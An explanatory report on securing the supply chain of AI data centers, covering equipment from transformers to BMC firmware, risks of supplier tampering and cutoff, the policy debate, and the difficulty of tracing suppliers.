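# Securing the Supply Chain of AI Data Centers

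## What goes into an AI data center and how a supplier can harm it

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. It also needs electrical equipment to bring in power, cooling to carry away heat, and a network fast enough to make thousands of machines work as one. The companies that design, make and deliver these parts form the site's supply chain, and they are based in many countries, including China. Work on securing that chain starts from the worry that a supplier, or a government that can give it orders, could alter the equipment before it arrives or stop delivering it.

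The industry usually measures these sites by IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The largest site running in November 2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI works largely from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and electrical losses add to the IT power. With Epoch AI's default multiplier of 1.2 for companies such as Amazon, New Carlisle would need roughly 1,240 MW at its peak.

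### From the grid to the chip

Power usually arrives from the grid at a voltage far too high for electronics. A transformer, a heavy assembly of copper windings around a steel core, lowers it. The core and windings contain no software, but the monitors and voltage regulators on large transformers often do. The power then goes to switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers that connect or isolate parts of the site. Modern switchgear usually contains software because it includes protective relays, small computers that measure the current and open a breaker when they detect a fault.

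An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the switchgear and the computers. It is a bank of batteries with electronics that switch over to them almost instantly when grid power fails. The batteries last for minutes, long enough for backup generators to start. A UPS runs on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it up and controls its hardware, and the generators also have programmed controllers. Power distribution units then split the supply among the rows of computers, and many of these units have meters that report over a network.

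Some of this equipment belongs to the electric utility and some to the site. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, sorts it by whether it sits in front of the meter (the grid's side), behind the meter (the customer's side), or off-grid, as "bridge power" for a site without a grid connection.

Operators also buy spares. A site that needs ten transformers and buys eleven has "N+1" redundancy, and one that buys twenty has "2N". Large facilities typically have N+1 for transformers and generators and 2N for UPS and power distribution units, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*. Spares protect well against one unit failing by chance but much less well against a bad supplier, because the spare often comes from the same factory with the same firmware.

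Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In a liquid-cooled site, pumps push coolant past the chips. The coolant carries the heat out of the rack and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors, as Epoch AI explains. The pipes, pumps and fans are mostly plain machinery, but controllers with software set the speed of the pumps and fans and open the valves. Engineers use the term operational technology for control systems that run physical equipment such as power, cooling and doors.

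The computers sit in racks, which are tall steel frames with no software. Each rack holds servers, which contain ordinary processors, memory, storage and several accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon have designed their own kinds. Accelerators, storage drives and network cards also have firmware. Servers use about 60% of a data center's power, according to CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025), a briefing from an association of power engineers. Storage and networking use about 5% each, and cooling uses 5% to 30%.

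Each server's main board also carries a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets operators control the server remotely even when the server is switched off. The BMC works independently of the server's operating system and usually has its own management network. It can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The draft ranks firmware threats among the most significant that AI data centers face. Malicious code in firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

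Two kinds of network link the accelerators. A very fast one, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects accelerators within a rack, and another, such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the racks. The switches that direct traffic on these networks run full operating systems. Over longer distances, signals travel as light through optical fibre, so each end of the fibre needs an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that converts between electrical signals and light. Modern transceivers contain a small controller with its own firmware.

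### Spying, sabotage and cutoff

Tampering for spying is a deliberate change to equipment, before or during delivery, that lets someone watch or copy what passes through it. Suppose a factory worker loads altered firmware onto the BMCs of a batch of servers. The servers work normally, but the altered controllers help an outsider copy the model weights. These are the numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run a copy of the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists management networks among the routes for such theft. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, however, and that much data is hard to move out unnoticed.

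Tampering for sabotage uses the same kind of access to break or degrade the site. A cooling controller could carry a hidden instruction that stops the pumps on a chosen date, and the chips would have to shut down within minutes or overheat. Slower damage would be harder to spot. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips escape factory tests and then return wrong results without any warning, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. They add that hardware in these dense sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. A saboteur who caused errors at about the ordinary rate might have decent cover. (This is speculation about what an attacker could do; Guo and Tomlinson treat silent corruption as a manufacturing problem.)

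Sabotage of power equipment in data centers could also disrupt the grid, as an accident in July 2024 suggests. A voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid at the same moment, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. That left a surplus of 1,500 MW, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent cascading outages. Someone who controlled the power equipment at that many sites could presumably cause the same thing on purpose.

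A cutoff is the loss of supply through an export ban, war, trade dispute or shortage. If a government bans exports of the batteries that a half-built site has ordered for its UPS, the site cannot open on time, even though nobody has tampered with any equipment. Electrical equipment may make up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but a delay anywhere in the power chain can halt the whole project, according to Digital Watch's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. A site already in operation would suffer later, when parts wore out and could not be replaced.

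These harms affect different equipment and need different remedies. A spy can gain almost nothing from a transformer core, but a cutoff of transformers can stop construction. Checking servers for altered firmware doesn't protect against a cutoff. Using a second supplier is the obvious remedy for a cutoff, but it adds another company that could tamper with the equipment.

An honest supplier can also let an attacker in by mistake, and NIST counts unintentional compromises of the supply chain alongside intentional ones. For example, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2024-54085 let an attacker skip the login and take control of a server. It was in BMC firmware from AMI, an American company whose code many server makers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* mentions.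 The flaw gave attackers much the same access as a planted backdoor (a hidden way in) would have. The main difference is that whoever plants a backdoor knows about it from the start, whereas a bug has to be found, and anyone might find it. A careful attacker would make a backdoor look like a bug, so investigators may never learn which one they have found.

How seriously a buyer should take these risks depends on the attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that most organisations need not worry about hardware backdoors, but that they are highly relevant when the adversary is one of the most capable states. Analysts often call protection against such states Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND set out in 2024. SL5 security could plausibly stop those states' top-priority operations. For hardware suppliers, the *SL5 Standard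 for AI Security* (2026) adopts NIST's existing guidance on supply chain risk.

### The size of the build-out

Together, five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. Not all of this goes into AI data centers, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' yearly total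 at $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

Estimates of the capacity under construction vary widely. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that the property company JLL counted 66 GW in North America in mid-2026. JLL's previous count was just over 35 GW (GlobeSt, *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years*, 2026). Its rival CBRE (2026) counted only 7.5 GW in the first half of 2026, but it covered eight established markets and appears to track space for lease. These differences in scope probably explain most of the gap. JLL's total includes 28 GW that companies are building for their own use, which leaves 38 GW, and JLL places 77% of all construction in newer "frontier" markets. If that share also holds for leased sites, about 9 GW of the leased capacity is in established markets,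 which is not far from CBRE's number. The wider count matters more for equipment orders, because a site in West Texas needs transformers and servers as much as one in Virginia does.

Developers have planned far more data centers than they are building. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 3,045 US projects that are not yet operating. Developers announced 819 projects in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025. Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, alone had about 7 GW of planned capacity (Quartz, 2026). Many of these projects will never be built. *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) does not say who made the estimate, but it reports that developers in Texas apply for grid connections at several candidate sites and may build at only one, which is a good reason to be cautious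 about announced plans.

Individual sites are growing too. The record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice New Carlisle's present size. As sites grow, each purchasing decision covers more machines, so a single compromised product affects more of them.

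### Who chooses the equipment

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, design some of their own chips and servers and buy the rest in bulk, so they have more influence over equipment than anyone else, but they do not control all of their sites. The 38 GW that JLL counts outside owner-occupied projects is for tenants, and hyperscalers are the biggest tenants. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Meta alone had $279 billion of future data center leases in mid-2026. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because capacity from third parties was late, according to Fitzgerald. Hyperscalers also get capacity from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and lease capacity to AI companies.

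An AI company may train its model on machines it rents from a cloud company, in a building the cloud company leases from a developer. The developer's contractors order the switchgear, the UPS and the chillers. A server maker picks the circuit boards, power supplies and BMC firmware, within the customer's specifications. The electric utility chooses the transformers and relays on its side of the meter. These companies often know little about their suppliers' suppliers.

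A server's brand is a poor guide to where its parts come from. A writer for the electronics trade outlet I-Connect007, who advocates for the industry and has a stake in the point, thinks it highly likely that the circuit boards in American-branded servers come from China or elsewhere in Asia. The accelerator also depends on many suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies along the chip supply chain, any of which could introduce a vulnerability.

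Large buyers can put security requirements in their requests for quotation, the documents that invite suppliers to bid, and then check the equipment that arrives. But Intel concedes in a white paper that buyers can practically evaluate only a small subset of the systems, and that the results may come after the rest are already running. Buyers could learn more from a bill of materials, which lists a product's components, their makers and sometimes their origin, and from attestation, a cryptographic proof from a device of what it is and what firmware it runs. However, a bill of materials is limited to what each supplier knows and will disclose, and attestation works only for devices built to provide it, which much of the electrical and cooling equipment is not.

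Government guidance follows the same divisions. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers the computing environment and discusses threats to its hardware, but leaves the power and cooling controls, the building, and the wider supply chain to a separate effort.

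## Why policy analysts want suppliers secured during the build-out

Most analysts who want action now argue from four premises. AI data centers contain things that hostile states want. The companies that own them spend too little on protection because other people would bear much of the loss. Protection costs less at the design stage than after construction. The equipment that buyers choose this year will stay in place for a long time. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich make the whole argument in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and other reports repeat parts of it. The premises apply to different equipment, and some have much better support than others.

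### What states want

Model weights are the obvious target for theft. RAND's 2024 report on securing them called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. According to IAPS, hundreds of millions of dollars of investment can go into a leading model's weights, and a thief can easily use them. Training methods are also valuable. Some are even harder to protect than weights because they are only a couple of lines of code, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

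States have also shown that they will attack data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard hit three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center that the Russian military used. As far as is known, neither attack went through an equipment supplier, so they are evidence that states have a motive to attack data centers, but not that they would do it through suppliers.

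The value of stolen weights may be falling, though. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, notes that Chinese models that anyone can download now perform close to the leading proprietary ones. A government whose own companies are that close gains less from stealing a model that is already on sale, but it would still gain from an early look at a model in training, and from sabotage. The threat to a site also grows with the capability of the models inside, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, so a campus that trains frontier models needs more protection than one that rents spare capacity to small firms.

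### Who pays for a breach

IAPS argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. IAPS gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that stricter server inspections cost $50 million and lower the chance of a successful theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the inspections are worth only $25 million to it, so it won't pay for them. If the same theft would cost the rest of the country another $5 billion in lost military and commercial advantage, the inspections are worth $275 million overall.

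Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, grants that companies also have natural incentives to protect themselves. For example, a five-hour outage in 2021 cost Amazon $34 million in revenue. This suggests that the underinvestment argument is stronger for spying than for cutoff or crude sabotage. Companies already have a reason to keep spares, because they lose money the same day their cooling pumps stop, but they may never find out that a foreign state has copied their model weights.

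Companies' security teams have limited resources and have to keep up with rapid development, according to *AI Integrity* (2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation by the American company Gladstone AI, reports that data center builders typically take their security requirements from contracts with the site's users, not from best practices. A tenant who doesn't ask for supplier checks may therefore not get them. IAPS points out that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

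In the harshest but weakest testimony, a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders know their security is poor and don't care, because falling behind in the race would hurt them more than a light penalty. The researcher said this was a guess, made without direct knowledge of what the leaders think.

None of these analysts measures the gap between what companies spend on security and what they should spend. The American Security Project gives a figure of at least $2 billion for extra cyber and physical defences by 2030, but its source is a property adviser's web page about data center costs. The figure is also suspiciously small, at about 0.25% of the $828 billion that five companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. If so little would close the gap, the companies would probably have spent it already. More money may not be enough either, since IAPS concedes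 that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

### Designing early and living with the result

IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting, and is sometimes the only option. Harris and Harris go further, saying security "can't be bolted on later". Their evidence is mostly about how long things take, and a cost comparison would help.

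The claim clearly holds for the building. Lee wants metal shielding around the hardware because outsiders can infer what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions. Adding a shielded room around racks that are already running would probably mean shutting them down and moving them. The claim also holds for chips, since nobody can redesign a chip's circuits after it is made.

The case for securing suppliers during the build-out is weaker for firmware, which operators can replace in place, and for parts that can be unplugged. Harris and Harris note that the BMC is modular in Nvidia's more recent Blackwell systems, so a buyer who came to distrust it could presumably replace it and keep the server. The case is also weaker for security measures that a site can add later. Harris and Harris describe a physical attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion site for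 at least six months, but a former special forces operator they interviewed said simple, cheap add-ons would block the lowest-cost versions.

How long a purchase lasts also depends on the equipment. A transformer can stay in service for decades, whereas operators usually replace AI servers within several years. The longest-lived parts tend to contain the least software, so a bad choice of transformer mainly causes problems with repairs and spare parts. Securing suppliers during the build-out probably matters most for protective relays and cooling controllers, which contain software and aren't often replaced.

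Waiting to secure suppliers works only if new ones can appear quickly when buyers want them. Harris and Harris expect moving production to the United States or its allies to take years, and conclude that the work has to start before politicians agree on how much security AI needs. RAND called in 2024 for investment "starting today" if AI systems were going to become much more capable over the next few years, which they since have. Waiting still has some advantages. A company that fixed its requirements in 2025 did so without Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, which appeared only in the summer of 2026. A security standard for AI data centers was IAPS's first recommendation, and the draft responds to the White House's call for technical standards for high-security sites, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert.

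Together, the premises make a good case for deciding early about equipment that is hard to replace and contains software, but they don't show that buyers should avoid everything made in China.

### What the studies are based on

The main studies differ a lot in how much evidence they are based on and how much they discuss equipment. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is by Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). The table compares it with the others.

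| Study | Evidence | Coverage of equipment suppliers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security | One of three neglected kinds of attack | A security standard; research funding; sharing of incident reports; mapping Chinese components and moving their supply |
| Harris and Harris | Over 100 interviews in 12 months; a site visit with former special forces operators | A full section | Make as many critical components as possible in the US; develop a new BMC chip |
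| Lee | Five interviews and over 100 sources | Spread across several layers of a framework | Technical, company and government measures for every layer |
| Plexal and GCSCC | A survey of 18 people and a workshop with 17 | One layer of five | Adapt existing standards; training; clearer accountability |
| American Security Project | Mostly published sources, gathered with graduate students | One paragraph | Make AI data centers a separate critical infrastructure sector; federal security baselines |

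IAPS focused on attacks that are unique to AI hardware, need the abilities of a state, or exploit weaknesses where several vendors share responsibility for the defence. Tampering by suppliers fits these criteria well, because a cloud company, a server maker and a firmware company can each assume that another has checked the product. IAPS's fourth recommendation is that governments comprehensively map which key components come from China, then shift those supply chains to more trusted places.

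Lee's framework has six layers: hardware and compute, network and storage, model and data, software and applications, physical access, and geopolitics. Lee thinks that experts already know most of the technical measures, but that companies lack policies requiring them and governments don't give companies enough incentive to adopt such policies. The framework works well as a checklist, but it doesn't rank the layers, so it is little help to a buyer who can afford to fix only two.

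The Oxford study is often less relevant than its title suggests, because Plexal and GCSCC use "supply chain" for everything that goes into an AI system, including training data and software. All three of their case studies concern data, models or software interfaces. Their best-known finding is that 78% of participants, presumably 14 of the 18 people surveyed, had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. Still, the result fits the earlier point that companies often know little about their suppliers' suppliers.

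Interviews are a good way to learn how an attack would work, what a site lacks, and who decides what to buy. A former intelligence officer may know methods that no equipment buyer has heard of. Interviews can't establish, however, how often suppliers tamper with equipment or how much a given defence would reduce the risk. To measure either, researchers would need inspection results from many devices or a reliable count of incidents, but the American Security Project notes that companies rarely report physical intrusions because no rule requires them to.

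Secrecy makes the interviews harder to assess. Harris and Harris argue that screening hardware as it arrives is not enough against an attacker that controls much of the supply chain, but they redact their description of the techniques that worry them. The redaction may be responsible, but readers have to take the point on trust. Their prediction about Chinese equipment is also hard to test. They expect delivery times to lengthen as China diverts parts to its own sites, but add that a clever government would let people blame the delays on ordinary shortages, so longer delivery times alone wouldn't show whether they are right.

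Claims can also become exaggerated when one report cites another. Harris and Harris wrote that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as backdoors. (They also wrote that Chinese-made transformers have contained backdoor electronics, linking to a story from CBN, a Christian broadcaster.) Lee cites them for the much stronger claim that Chinese companies exclusively manufacture most transformer substations. But only about 10% of high-power transformers in the United States come from China, according to *Building greater resilience and capacity in the US national security industrial base*, a November 2025 Brookings Institution paper by O'Hanlon, Wosińska and colleagues. That figure is compatible with Harris and Harris's claim about components, but not with Lee's claim.

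Agreement among these five reports is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because the same people are involved in several of them. Lee cites both Harris and Harris and a TIME article about their investigation, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Lee also interviewed Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and relies on that institute's list of technical measures. CNAS, a Washington think tank, thanks Grunewald for comments on drafts of its report on global computing power. Such overlap is normal in a small field.

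### Who the experts are and what they gain

Think tanks supply much of the published work. RAND funded its study of electrical equipment from its own income and from philanthropic gifts and grants. Lee wrote as a fellow in a New America cybersecurity programme. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between the British government, universities and companies, supported the work of GCSCC and Plexal, which is one of its partners. IAPS does not name a funder in its summary. None of these organisations sells transformers or servers, although a think tank that studies a threat benefits when officials take it seriously.

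Former soldiers and intelligence officers know what states can do, and they tend to set a very high standard for security. One former official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished component. The official was comparing advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction, and a reader who doesn't accept that comparison has little reason to accept the standard. Gladstone AI has an interest of its own, since it offers officials further recommendations on request.

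The Coalition for Prosperous America lobbies for American producers, including manufacturers, who gain directly from limits on imports. Its paper *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts US imports of data center hardware at $653 billion, or 18.6% of all US goods imports. Nearly $580 billion of this is computing equipment, including networking, cooling and cables, and the rest is transformers, switchgear and batteries. Many of these transformers, batteries and cables seem likely to go into other buildings, so the total probably reflects American imports of electrical and electronic goods in general more than imports for AI.

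Security companies have a commercial interest in warning about attacks. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, argues that the supply chain of AI data centers is a large target for attackers. Cisco, Fortinet and BAE Systems, which all sell security products or services, took part in the work of Plexal and GCSCC. These companies see attacks that academics don't, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Their data is usually more useful than their conclusions, and Eclypsium's data supports the main objection to its argument.

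### Easier ways in

Attackers rarely need altered hardware. Eclypsium cites Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which stolen or misused passwords were still the most common way in, followed closely by software flaws. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that most breaches don't begin with hardware altered at the factory. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs similarly found that AI data centers face largely the same risks as ordinary ones, although a breach can do more damage.

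The AI companies were also open to easier attacks. In mid-2025 none of them met RAND's Security Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A spy who can bribe an engineer or buy a password has no reason to spend years infiltrating a circuit board factory. Someone can steal a secret that fits in a few lines of code by memorizing it. Sabotage can be cheap too, as with the $20,000 attack that Harris and Harris found and describe. On this view, the money spent on inspecting Chinese switchgear would do more good if it went to passwords, software updates and background checks.

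Supporters of supplier security reasonably reply that surveys of breaches mostly count ordinary attacks that somebody noticed, so they would not include a state's successful tampering with firmware. As companies close the easier routes, the best attackers will move to the harder ones. One altered product can reach many sites at once. And while a company can change its password rules in weeks, it can't easily replace the controllers in a finished building.

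The weight of this objection depends on how well other defences work when the hardware is untrustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which takes hardware backdoors seriously, leaves open the possibility that several layers of standard security would be enough even with insecure AI chips. If so, isolating equipment could replace some of the effort to prove that it is clean. The objection seems right about where most companies should spend their next dollar, but it is less convincing about equipment orders, which companies have to place now regardless of how they handle basic security such as passwords.

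### How far "national security" can stretch

Almost any import can become a security threat if an analyst tries hard enough. O'Hanlon and colleagues complain that "national security" has become a catchall, and that a government that tries to protect everything will fail to protect what matters. They propose that a supply chain should count only when three conditions coincide:

- An adversary who disrupted it would rapidly threaten lives, national defence or essential parts of the economy.
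- Substitutes are unavailable, or nobody can mobilise them quickly.
- Allies or domestic investment can't realistically provide extra capacity in time.

The test excludes many dependencies. The United States depends heavily on China for solar panels, but O'Hanlon and colleagues think it could cope with losing them, since a slower move to solar power would not bring down the economy. They worry more about rare earth elements, which are used in grids, weapons and medical scanners and are mostly processed in China.

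They don't apply the test to AI data centers, but the results would probably be mixed. If China stopped selling batteries for half-built sites, construction would slow but few people would be in immediate danger, which resembles the solar panel case. Parts for sites already in operation are a stronger candidate, because other services increasingly depend on those sites. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses of AI whose output is the main basis for important decisions. Even so, the first condition would hold only if the country lost many sites or particularly important ones.

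The test mainly concerns supply cutoffs, but O'Hanlon and colleagues make exceptions for tampering. They think some technologies should never come from a rival, even if supplies are plentiful, because someone could activate hidden malware in a crisis. Their examples include port cranes, electric cars and fragile parts of dams, and they have the same worry about transformers. The exception is sensible, but without a limit it could cover much of what the test excludes, since so much modern equipment contains software. A reasonable limit would consider which systems a device can reach and how much damage it could do.

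Analysts who favour tougher action also see the danger of going too far. A paper from Carnegie Mellon University warns that the United States depends on China for many of the tools it needs to modernise its grid. At *The Electrotech Stack at Risk*, a 2026 event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the host warned that overcorrection stalls promising technologies and that indecision gives ground to Beijing. Brackett sees a similar problem in defining "AI supply chain", because governments can't set priorities if the term covers too much and miss risks if it covers too little. Brackett wants the US government to specify which components each programme covers, which would at least make it harder to add unrelated imports later.

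### Trusted countries

Equipment from friendly countries can still be insecure. The BMC flaw described earlier was in American firmware, and SolarWinds, whose software update carried malicious code to thousands of networks in 2020, is an American company. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky, but accepts that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

The country of origin still matters because it affects how hard an attack is. The Chinese government can give orders to a Chinese manufacturer, but to tamper with a Taiwanese or American product, it has to recruit an employee or break into the company, and it risks discovery by people who would report it. A capable state might still manage this, so a buyer who switches to a trusted supplier should keep checking the equipment. However, Brackett finds no meaningful consensus on how to evaluate whether AI infrastructure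 is trustworthy.

A trusted supplier can become a more attractive target if everyone switches to it. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the world's BMC chips, according to Harris and Harris, who expect that China is already trying to infiltrate it. They want an American alternative simple enough to audit. They also want buyers to require more than one supplier, including for firmware, so that a single break-in could not reach most of the world's servers.

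## Tracing where equipment comes from and ranking the risks

WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, recommends tracing a site's power, cooling, control, security and network systems during planning. For each system, the developer should find out where companies design, make, assemble, program, update and service the equipment, including its firmware and software, and who ultimately owns or controls the vendor.

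The answers often point to several countries. Cignal AI, a market research firm that covers optical networking, gives the example of a transceiver from TeraHop, a brand that the Chinese company Innolight uses for its business outside China. The transceiver might contain a signal-processing chip from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies, and be assembled in Malaysia. A buyer could classify it as Malaysian based on where it was assembled or Chinese based on who owns the supplier.

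Which part of a device's origin matters most depends on the harm. The location of factories and raw materials matters most if supply is cut off, while the main concern with tampering is usually which company writes and signs the firmware. Signing adds a cryptographic signature that the device checks before it accepts an update. In 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, asked for comments on what it means for a company to have "produced" a device. Two makers of wireless modules had already given it conflicting advice. Eagle Electronics, an American company, wanted the FCC to disregard a foreign original design if an American company now controls the design, is the only one to sign the firmware, and blocks updates from anyone else. Telit Cinterion wanted the definition to cover any company that designs or manufactures the device, signs its firmware, controls its update system or holds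 the cryptographic keys. Each company would presumably gain from its own definition, but both made control of the firmware part of the test.

### Supplier tiers and bills of materials

Companies sort their suppliers into tiers. For a data center developer, the server maker is a first-tier supplier, the company that sells circuit boards to the server maker is second-tier, and the makers of the chips on those boards are third-tier. Below them are chip factories and producers of raw materials.

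A hardware bill of materials records these layers as nested lists, which hold more detail than a single "country of origin" field can. In CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), the list for a finished product names its main assemblies, and every assembly that contains smaller parts has its own list. A server's list would include the main board, and the main board's list would include the BMC chip. The chip's entry would name the company that sells it, the factory that fabricated it, and the company that packaged and tested it, along with where the fabrication, packaging, and testing took place. The format also lists a brand's head office separately from the factory of the contract manufacturer that builds its products.

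These lists are most useful when circumstances change. If Shenzhen went into lockdown, to use CISA's example, a buyer with good lists could search them for suppliers in that city and see which products would run short. A buyer can also check an old parts list against a new list of banned companies, whereas a supplier's promise that it complies with current restrictions doesn't cover restrictions added later.

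However, the format covers only part of WilmerHale's checklist. It records where companies make and assemble parts, and it can name the firmware's provider, but it does not trace where the firmware came from. It has no fields for who updates or services the product. It also describes the product at the time of sale, so a manufacturer that later switches to another chip would have to issue a new list.

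CISA's format is voluntary, but the FCC has proposed requiring hardware and software lists from companies that need its approval to sell electronics in the United States. It estimates that a hardware list may cost up to $10,000 per product and a software list under $5,000 per existing program, and that about half of products already meet the requirements. If these estimates are right, lists for a site with 500 different products, each with one program, would cost at most $7.5 million, and the vendors could spread the cost over all their customers. The FCC has asked companies to correct its estimates, which don't seem to include the cost of checking that the lists are true.

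### Where tracing fails

The best evidence on tracing comes from the US Department of Defense, which has over 200,000 suppliers and has tried for years to find out who they are. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government's main procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96% by value of the goods the department buys. But the database records only one country for each product and nothing about the suppliers of its parts. It lists 114 of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter as American, even though some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets.

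The department began a separate effort in 2020 to trace the F-35's suppliers. By April 2025 it knew which countries the first two tiers of suppliers were in for 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts, but it knew the countries of less than 10% of all the suppliers of components and raw materials for those parts. Untraced suppliers can be in different countries from the known ones. The known suppliers of the Reaper drone were mostly American, with some in Europe, but a deeper study found Chinese involvement further down the supply chain.

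The Army did better with ammunition. It found several Chinese sources in the supply chain for artillery shells, and its officials say it succeeded because the department develops the designs and owns the rights to them. Hyperscalers that design their own servers probably have a similar advantage over developers that buy finished products.

Most of the other difficulties come from relying on suppliers to report on themselves. A Pentagon logistics agency surveyed 63 suppliers. Of these, 37 agreed to take part, and only five had sent complete answers. Those that declined cited the extra work, their trade secrets and having no contractual duty to answer. Suppliers also have a reason not to report problems. The Pentagon learned about the F-35 magnets from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. An official told GAO that production then stopped for six months in both 2023 and 2024, and that payments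 to the contractor stopped too.

Some companies may lie about where their equipment comes from. The FCC alleges that a drone company, Odyssey Robot, falsely claimed that its foreign-made drones came from the United States. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, though the rules didn't require it to, and the assembler said it had never built the drones.

Relabelling makes tracing harder still, because the same device can appear under several names. In February 2024 researchers disclosed security flaws in doorbell cameras from a company called Eken, and an FCC commissioner wrote to the retailers. Twelve days after those letters, another company, Converge Beauty, obtained new approval numbers for electrically identical cameras, with paperwork that Eken's employees had signed. The FCC says it has no quick way to find all the copies of a device that turns out to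 be insecure. Brands in AI data centers relabel equipment too, though openly. Nvidia sells transceivers that other companies make, and Innolight and another Chinese company, Eoptolink, supply about 60% of its 800-gigabit modules, according to Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, which credits the estimate to Counterpoint Research. (Fusion Worldwide sells electronic parts, so it gains when buyers worry about supply.)

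Buyers can pay for tools that piece together supply chains from shipping records, company filings and press releases. The Air Force assessed three of these tools in 2024 and found them 60% to 70% accurate. They reported risks that did not exist and missed some suppliers. That is accurate enough to decide where to look first, but not to clear a product. Site visits can reveal things that the data misses. Officials visiting Lockheed Martin noticed that robotic arms on the F-35 assembly line came from a German manufacturer that now has a Chinese owner.

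A developer has less influence over suppliers than the Pentagon does, but it can ask for information before it signs a contract. Defense officials disagree about the cost of asking. Some say suppliers already have the data in their inventory systems, while others expect large price increases, particularly if the request comes after a contract is in place. GAO recommended testing contract clauses that require suppliers to disclose countries of origin, and it still listed the recommendation as open as of a January 2026 update.

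### What the import figures count

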